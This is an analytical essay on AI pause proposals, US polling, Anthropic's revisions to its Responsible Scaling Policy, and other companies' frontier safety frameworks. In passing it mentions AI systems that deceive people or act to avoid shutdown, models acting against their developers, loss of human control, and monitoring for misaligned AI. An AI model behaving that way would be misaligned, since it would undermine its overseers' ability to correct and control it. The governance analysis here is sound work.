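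In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. This would have prevented people who had failed to get regulation at the federal level from seeking it in state legislatures. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

### The reasons for refusing

Some critics of the letter asked what anyone would do with six months. The institute hoped that the companies would use the time to coordinate, and admitted that its wider proposals, such as new regulators, would take longer. It cited a precedent from genetic engineering, where biologists called for a halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar in California about seven months later, and agreed on rules for resuming the work. A short pause can therefore be long enough to write rules, though the biologists already knew which experiments worried them, and few had a product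 to delay.

AI companies had no agreed tests for dangerous abilities in early 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks that September and December, which showed that companies could write basic rules in roughly the time the institute had asked for, without a halt. The objection is therefore fair against a fixed six-month pause. It is weaker against a conditional prohibition, which lasts until the work is done, though the worry there is that nobody could ever meet the condition.

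Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, argued in April 2023 that a pause would delay benefits in areas such as education and health care. He was right about the delay. During a six-month pause, people would keep the current model but go without whatever the next one would have added for half a year. That loss would be worth accepting for even a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, though the pause would achieve nothing if nobody used the time well. A permanent ban is much harder to defend because the losses would never stop growing. The statement's supporters say that people can get the medical and scientific benefits from narrower, controllable tools. They have not shown where such tools end and superintelligence begins, and a general model can be both a useful tool and a step towards something more dangerous.

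The 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause but did not say how anyone would verify it. Its proposed ban on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" is also hard to apply, because nobody knows exactly how powerful a system will be until it exists. The institute suggested using the amount of computation as a stand-in, since a regulator can set that limit in advance. This is workable for very large runs, which need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above a set amount of computation, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed limit catches less each year. Checking a handful of companies for six months looks feasible, but a permanent worldwide halt would need something like the intrusive inspections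 that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

The most common objection concerned rivals. According to The Deep View's *Despite global pressure, Americans want the tech industry to slow down*, a 2024 account of the aftermath, the technology sector replied that nothing would oblige other countries to stop even if America and Europe did. The institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system they cannot control. The claim about catching up was plausible for foreign rivals in 2023, but a six-month lead over another American company could be worth a great deal of money.

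The objection is strong against a company stopping alone, and Anthropic later used it to justify revising its own promises. It is weaker against the actual demand, which was for all the key actors to pause. Rejecting that demand requires believing that an agreement is impossible or undesirable. The United States and China both attended the Bletchley summit, but no published record shows that either government tested whether the other would agree.

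### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters began asking about a pause within days. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". About 69 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but the question gave only the signatories' case. Later the same month, the research group Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Support was lower, at 51 per cent, with 25 per cent opposed. AI Impacts' collection of polls includes one on a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research, which 49 per cent favoured and 25 per cent opposed. Without YouGov's more loaded question, the polls show roughly half of Americans in favour of a pause in 2023 and a quarter against.

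Support in later polls was at least as high, though the questions changed too. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 per cent favoured pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Just before the 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute released *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey in which 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed.

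Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, since only 5 per cent chose developing it "as quickly as possible". However, the polling firm's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), classes 16 per cent as ambiguous and another 16 per cent as "bought in" because they accepted either the fastest possible development or development through normal business processes.

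In the same survey, 72 per cent of the respondents who knew most about what AI can do wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, against 49 per cent of those who knew least. Lukes might have liked this result, since he thought people's real interests show in what they choose when they are informed and free. However, respondents scored points on the knowledge quiz for answering that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people who find AI alarming would tend to give those answers. By contrast, 52 per cent of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development on a related question, although their jobs may have influenced them.

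By 2026, more pollsters were asking about speed. In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted the newest of these polls in late September. Their *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent held this view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

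The most useful poll for judging the others is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters to compare a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, with each of two alternatives. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21.

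| Poll | Sample | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some AI development | 69% for, 13% against |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Pause, with both sides' views | 51% for, 25% against |
| Verasight, July to August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Pause until stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against |
| Bryson Gillette, September to October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should develop | 64% not until proven safe, or never |
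| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders and Casar proposal | 68% for, 25% against |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Whoever picks the alternatives can therefore move support for a halt by some 40 points, the kind of power Dahl attributed to the publisher Henry Luce. Voters who prefer standards do not necessarily reject a halt, because the standards on offer were supposed to stop AI from escaping human control, and a voter who expects them to work does not need a ban. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That figure is probably too high, since people tend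 to agree with statements that pollsters put to them.

A poll can show that a wish is shared beyond the analyst and the people who sign letters, but not that anybody pressed the demand on a decision-maker or blocked it. It also says little about how much people care. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and warned that questions on an unfamiliar subject can produce "pseudo-opinions". Crenson's explanation of dirty air would fit such a public, since politicians seldom have much to fear from a widespread but mild preference.

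### Rejected, or kept off the agenda?

The call for a six-month pause easily meets the first two conditions for a non-decision. Companies were choosing whether to train larger models, and people publicly asked them to stop. The evidence is weaker that a barrier kept the demand from being considered and that rival explanations fail. Executives and a senior senator knew about the demand and gave reasons for refusing it, some of them good. A pluralist would say that the Future of Life Institute simply lost, which seems right for the pause in particular. It is less clear what happened inside the companies, because none had a procedure that required its board to consider the letter, and the public does not know whether any board did.

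The summits look more like a non-decision. The governments knew of the demand, had assembled the countries whose agreement it needed, and planned tests for future models on the assumption that training would continue. Yet no public record shows a delegation proposing to discuss a halt and being refused. The governments may all have thought a halt was a bad idea, or have seen no workable text to discuss, since the letter included no method for verifying a pause. The record shows that the summit declarations took continued training for granted, but not that anyone suppressed the question.

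The conditional prohibition proposed in 2025 had been neither formally heard nor formally rejected by the end of that year, but ten weeks without an official response is limited evidence. On Kingdon's account, the idea would advance once somebody attached a procedure to it, and the bill that Sanders and Casar announced eleven months later included a regulator.

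## Anthropic's scaling policy and the promise to stop training

In September 2023, two years before the *Statement on Superintelligence*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training its models under certain conditions. The policy was the first frontier safety framework, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have also drawn on these frameworks.

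Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model became capable enough to need them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

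The promise was strong because it covered training. If tests halfway through a training run had shown that a model would soon be able to help amateurs make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have had to stop the run until engineers finished securing the model's weights, even if it did not plan to sell the model. Under this promise, as under other if-then commitments, the only objection that counted was a missing safeguard.

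Anthropic's promise to stop training always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. If another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and press the US government to act. Anthropic still announced that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think many people took the promise to be binding.

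Anthropic also gave itself more discretion over when the promise applied. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 replaced tests chosen in advance with an overall argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also allowed six months between full assessments instead of three, because the old schedule had left testers too little time to improve their methods. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the current one. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted to a few small breaches of version 1.0, including a round of tests finished three days late.

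In May 2025 Anthropic applied the next level of safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. These included filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the weights. That month, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that people were more likely to misuse the model by tricking it than by stealing it. This may be right, but a company that can change a condition in the same month it applies is less constrained than it appears from its promise.

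### What Anthropic removed in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the promise to stop training. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is widest for AI that can automate research, including AI research. For such systems, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, test its models for dangerous aims, and keep logs of all critical AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. Each developer should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not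 cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had earlier presented some of these measures, including security against theft by governments, as its own commitments.

Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It also began publishing a list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It publicly grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

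Anthropic then revised the policy four times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it chose, and in version 3.4 it writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Any company is free to pause, so these statements describe Anthropic's intentions but don't bind it. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, appears to be the latest. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still quoted it as the current policy in mid-November.

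### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what all developers do, so society has reason to care about the total risk rather than any one company's share. If one developer stops to work on safeguards while others continue without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances. The one that stopped also loses its ability to do useful safety research and to benefit the public in other ways. A promise to stop regardless of what others do could therefore oblige a careful company to make the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

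The argument shifts the focus from absolute risk (the chance that a company's model causes a catastrophe) to marginal risk (how much the model changes the total risk). The same model can exceed a limit on absolute risk but stay within a limit on marginal risk.

Company A has trained a model with a 4 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. Its policy allows no more than 1 in 1,000, so the model exceeds the limit. Two rivals already sell models with weaker safeguards, each with a risk of 10 in 1,000. If A releases its model, the total risk from the three models is about 24 in 1,000.

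If A holds the model back, some people who would have misused it turn to a rival's model, which adds 3. Rivals also can't copy the safety techniques A would have developed, which adds another 2 and brings the total to 25. Releasing the model lowers the total by 1 in 1,000, so it passes a marginal standard that forbids only an increase.

The result depends on A's assumptions about other people. The table changes one assumption at a time, with all risks per 1,000:

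| Assumption | Total if A releases | Total if A holds back | Marginal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 24 | 25 | Pass |
| Fewer misusers switch to rivals, adding 1 instead of 3 | 24 | 23 | Fail |
| Rivals would not have copied A's safety techniques | 24 | 23 | Fail |
| A's release spurs rivals to move faster, adding 2 | 26 | 25 | Fail |
| Holding back has a 20% chance of prompting a law that halves the rivals' risk | 24 | 22.5 | Fail |

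The model is the same in every row and always fails the absolute standard. To apply that standard, A's engineers only need to estimate how dangerous their own model is, which is already hard. To apply the marginal standard, they also need to forecast what criminals, competitors and legislators will do. In the last row, even an 8 per cent chance of such a law would cancel the advantage of releasing.

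Anthropic acknowledges in its first *Risk Report* (February 2026) that it may speed up other AI developers. They can train their models on Claude's outputs, learn from leaked methods, or attract investors because Anthropic has shown that AI is profitable. Anthropic also writes that it "isn't obvious" whether faster development raises or lowers risk overall. For example, it might leave less time for safety research and regulation, or it might preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states.

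The research assumption is more plausible, because it is easier to study the dangers of advanced models if you have one. But this supports training a model more than selling one, except insofar as sales pay for the research. Williams and Freund thought that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to address the collective problem, though nobody knows how likely governments were to respond.

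The marginal standard also has a weakness when every company uses it. If all three companies in the example met the absolute limit, the total risk would be at most 3 in 1,000. If each carries on because it thinks the other two would fill any gap it left, the total stays at 24 in 1,000. Anthropic's industry recommendations are an attempt to avoid this problem, and in the February report Anthropic considers how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. For Company A, that figure would be 12 in 1,000. Publishing it is useful, but Anthropic has not set a level at which it would have to stop.

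### Who answers the question in a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one, it must explain whether it believes the benefits of its work justify the risks, and if so why. That question is close to whether a system should be trained at all, and few companies have asked it of themselves in writing.

Company experts draft the report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for "any downstream deployment or development plans". They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. If a marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the report, and Anthropic must describe how its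 safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. This is a sensible check on the argument that is easiest to abuse, but the people who want to use the argument also decide how large a role it played.

The timing is less favourable to a refusal, because Anthropic does not have to publish any of its risk analysis before a training run. A Risk Report covers models that are already public, along with internally deployed models that Anthropic thinks pose significantly greater risks. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer does approve "relevant" development decisions, which could include starting a training run, but Anthropic does not define which decisions are relevant.

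In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that halting AI is infeasible and undesirable, but that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic has not said what level of risk would require that conclusion, or what would follow from it.

In February, Anthropic rated each of its priority risks as low or very low and concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it listed included safety techniques, advice to policymakers and discounts for nonprofits. It argued that most of them depend on its being a leading AI company. The case is partly circular, because Anthropic justifies building frontier models by what it can do as a company that builds them. However, its staff wrote that they would not preserve its leading position "at all costs".

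Some of the evidence was thin. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, reviewed the February findings on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

In the second report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act on aims their developers did not intend) from very low to low. It also revealed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered some contractors' conversations for eleven months, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic again concluded that its work passed the cost-benefit test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company could not be objective about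 this, writing "They would think that" in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But he praised Anthropic for disclosing embarrassing mistakes that it could have kept quiet.

An impartial judge who thought the risks were low might also have given two favourable answers, so those answers don't show that the procedure is a formality. It will face a harder test when Anthropic rates one of the risks as high and still wants to continue.

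Outsiders can comment on the reports but cannot overrule them. Anthropic must commission an external review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, though Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds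 that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is real and fits Anthropic's own worry about speeding up its rivals, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR on much of what it found.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The remaining part of the promise to stop training is in Appendix A of version 3.4. Two commitments there can require Anthropic to delay training, and both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold.

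One applies when Anthropic is in the lead. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This fits the argument about marginal risk, because users cannot switch to an equally dangerous model if none exists.

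The other commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match their overall level of protection, and will delay its own work until it can. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but this third commitment does not require any delay.

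Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that people who want a halt fear most. The commitments may also fail to apply when Anthropic lacks information. A company rarely has clear evidence of what its rivals will build next, and a single secretive developer could prevent it from having strong evidence about all of them. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough and have to use its judgement.

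Under the old policy, the strict safeguards were the default, and Anthropic could relax them only with evidence that a competitor was careless. Now it has to adopt the stricter safeguards only if it has evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind. If Anthropic knows little about its competitors, it can therefore continue where the old policy required it to stop. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. It may matter more than the loss of the word "pause", since both versions made exceptions based on what competitors do.

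These commitments became more pressing in November 2026. Zinner reports that Anthropic said, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met the automated research threshold. The threshold is met if, for example, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold.

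The threshold had been hard to apply for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner writes that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

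Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models later that month.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Some people accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to keep it at the higher safety levels, and had reserved a way out from the start. But for more than two years it had publicly described the policy as a commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the removal of "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new policy. People who had relied on those commitments were entitled to feel misled, as Williams and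 Freund accept, because Anthropic had seen them treat the promise as binding and had not corrected them.

The strongest defence is that Anthropic was candid. Williams and Freund think it had three options. It could keep the promise and stop, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

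A fourth option would have been to keep the default of stopping training and let an outside body judge whether competitors' behaviour justified an exception. That would have dealt with the temptation to understate marginal risk. But Anthropic would have had to find a body able to do the job, and would have risked a damaging refusal that it could not overrule. Anthropic writes that third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

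Anthropic (2026) also defended the change by saying that the old thresholds had proved unworkable. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such unclear evidence persuaded few people.

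That is a good reason to doubt that thresholds can win political arguments, but a weaker reason to drop the promise, because Anthropic had handled the uncertainty about biology by applying the stricter safeguards anyway. Williams and Freund point out that when crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed one. Under the new policy, Anthropic has less to lose by being frank. In its November filing, it declared the research threshold met without waiting for proof from its current models, which is some evidence that the new policy encourages frankness.

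Anthropic's other practical reason was that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that security good enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic concluded that the promise was unrealistic. Critics can accept the same finding and draw the opposite conclusion, because the promise was meant for cases in which a company can build a dangerous model but cannot yet protect it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether one company pausing alone would reduce the total risk, and Anthropic has published no estimate of that.

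Williams and Freund also argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in this direction and plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. These promises would be a small burden, and the argument about competitors is no reason to refuse them.

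Mowshowitz expects leading companies to act sensibly when a model seems dangerous, but to rewrite or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it and seems harmless. If-then commitments were supposed to prevent this by fixing the response in advance. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they should need much better reasons to do so when a model is about to cross a threshold.

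### The five questions in 2023 and 2026

The table classifies the five questions for both versions, using Williams and Freund's account of version 1.0.

| Question | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Should this system be trained at all? | Open: missing safeguards stop training | Open: executives can stop development, but must do so only in the cases in Appendix A |
| Who decides? | Settled: Anthropic applies its own thresholds | Answered with reasons: Anthropic's executives, until outside bodies can |
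| Which harms count? | Settled: catastrophic ones | Answered with reasons: catastrophic ones, because other policies deal with the rest |
| How much risk is tolerable? | Settled: an acceptable absolute level, set by the required safeguards | Open: executives weigh risks against benefits in each Risk Report |
| What follows if others go ahead? | Settled: keep the safeguards, except in an extreme emergency | Answered with reasons: Anthropic may continue, because a lone pause could make the world less safe |

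By this count Anthropic has opened the question of how much risk is tolerable and given reasons for three answers, yet it is freer to train a dangerous model than it was in 2023. A question can be open even when the people in charge have complete discretion over the answer. The settled level of tolerable risk used to limit the risk Anthropic could take, but its executives can now accept more if they think the benefits are large enough, and critics can at least read their reasons.

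Bachrach and Baratz would not have called the change a non-decision, because Anthropic considered whether to keep its promise, made a decision and published its argument. But Bachrach and Baratz also listed rule changes as one way to make later demands easier to reject, intentionally or not, and here the effect on staff is easy to trace.

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic believes that a new model is too dangerous to train with the safeguards available. Under version 1.0 of the policy, she could point to a missing safeguard and argue that continuing would break the policy. Under version 3.4, training the model is probably no longer a breach. She can report breaches anonymously, the company promises to protect her from retaliation, and no agreement with Anthropic may stop her from raising safety concerns in public. She can also object when the company asks for comments on a Risk Report, and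 her comments may reach the board. But to stop the training, she would have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the risks outweigh the benefits.

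## The Seoul commitments, the frameworks written under them, and the scorecards that grade them

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to a version of Anthropic's promise to stop training under some conditions. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement. Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed, as did companies from Canada, France, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

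The commitments are short and voluntary. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company would set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

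A commitment not to develop or deploy rules out both, which makes it stronger than the Frontier Model Forum's promise to pause one or the other.

The clause's weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges whether any safeguard would work. Home governments and other "trusted actors" give input on the thresholds "as appropriate", and the company must explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments, "if at all". It must also explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, which makes it harder to pick a threshold that no model could reach. But nobody else can reject its choice. A company must assess risks before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". It could therefore test only finished models, and learn that a model crosses a threshold only after developing it.

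The companies also kept the right to change their approach, as long as they publish their reasons.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published one by the time of the summit, Google only four days earlier. This fits Kingdon's account, since governments and companies had a template for thresholds and safeguards ready when the policy window opened. The companies also accepted in writing that some models should not exist, which goes further than anything in the Bletchley declaration.

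### One clause in five frameworks

Suppose a company is halfway through training a model that already gives chemistry students serious help with making a nerve agent. Its engineers have secured the weights against theft, but every filter they try is easy to bypass. Under the Seoul clause, the company should stop if its thresholds cover chemical weapons. Its obligations under its own framework are less clear, because those frameworks differ between companies.

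In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft writes that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices catch up. It runs a first round of tests during and after pretraining, after the later stages of training, and before deployment, partly so that it can pause if a model improves sharply. A pause could therefore come before training ends. Microsoft names the executives who approve a deployment but nobody who orders a pause.

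Google could finish training the model and let its own staff use it. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two conditions for a model that passes a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks. The weights must be adequately secured, which the engineers in the example have done, and safeguards against misuse must bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Google requires the safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that can greatly speed up AI research, Google also requires safeguards before high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research, but not before further development.

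Google has a reasonable case for this when the danger is misuse, because outsiders cannot misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it. The case is weaker for a model that might act against its own developers. The security condition is also looser than it first appears. Google can satisfy it by reaching a recommended level of security, by judging that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, or by matching what other companies do for similar models, which is easy if those companies protect their models badly.

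Meta's first framework (Meta, 2025) labelled the most dangerous class of models "Stop development" and the class below it "Do not release". The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, labels these classes "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

The rules changed less than the labels, although the change looks like a broken promise. The old stop was already a pause while staff looked for safeguards or other barriers to a catastrophe. Under the new rules, Meta will still continue development only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It has also made the top two classes easier to reach. Under the old framework, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack depended on it. Now a model also counts as critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta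 also writes that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which fits poorly with the new label.

Meta would probably put the chemistry model in the second class, because the danger comes from releasing it and the weights are safe. Meta could then keep training the model but not release it. The first framework would probably have led to the same result.

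Meta handled the change less well than it wrote the rules. It listed the new labels in its change log without giving reasons there, although it promises in the same document to justify its modifications, and the Seoul commitments also call for reasons. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new framework "more rigorous" but does not mention that the word "stop" was removed. Meta also says that after seeing a model's final assessment, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more testing, require more safeguards, or approve deployment. It does not list permanently refusing deployment as an option.

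xAI, which makes the Grok models, moved in the other direction on training and gave something up in the process. xAI (2025) set numerical limits for deployment in its December framework: a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to lie. Six months later, xAI (2026) wrote that it would go ahead with the development, sale or use of a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". This covers training, and follows an EU code of practice that xAI cites for much of its terminology. But both numbers are gone. An outsider with a set of suitable questions could have checked whether Grok answered more than 5 per cent of them, and has no way to check whether a risk is acceptable to xAI. If the risk is too high, xAI may limit a model's features to trusted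 customers, add controls or assess the model again. It does not mention abandoning a model.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is the oldest of the five and dates from the Paris summit. Amazon sets "critical capability thresholds" and will not deploy a Nova model that exceeds one unless appropriate safeguards are in place. Because this rule concerns release, Amazon could finish training the chemistry model and keep it.

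| Company | Document | Date | What became of the promise not to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Kept, as a pause in development and deployment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 7 April 2026 | Kept for the most dangerous class, under a softer label |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Narrowed to release, except that poor security can block training |
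| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | Kept in general terms, with no stated limit |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Narrowed to release |

Even companies that kept the promise rely on test results from a model that already partly exists. Meta comes closest to deciding earlier. Before it builds a model, it writes down the abilities it expects, the intended uses and benefits, and the computing power required. It uses this description to choose comparable models and plan its tests, but does not ask anyone to approve the project based on it. Meta therefore makes no decision under the framework at the point when it would lose least by refusing to build the model. Its executives must still approve the spending through some other process, and may discuss the risks when they do.

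### Which harms count

All five companies count chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Their lists differ after that.

| Harm | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Under study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | As part of loss of control | Yes | No | Yes |
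| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes, without thresholds | Yes | No |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes, as exploratory | No | Yes, without thresholds | Yes | No |

Meta gives the fullest reasons for what it leaves out. Its framework covers a harm only if it passes four tests. Meta must be able to trace a plausible path to the harm and simulate the steps. The harm must be catastrophic. It must also be new, meaning that people could not cause it at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. Finally, its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass unemployment, a concern raised in the 2023 letter, would fail the last test however bad it became, because it would build up over years and governments could do something about it. Meta accepts that gradual harms can be serious and leaves them to its other safety processes.

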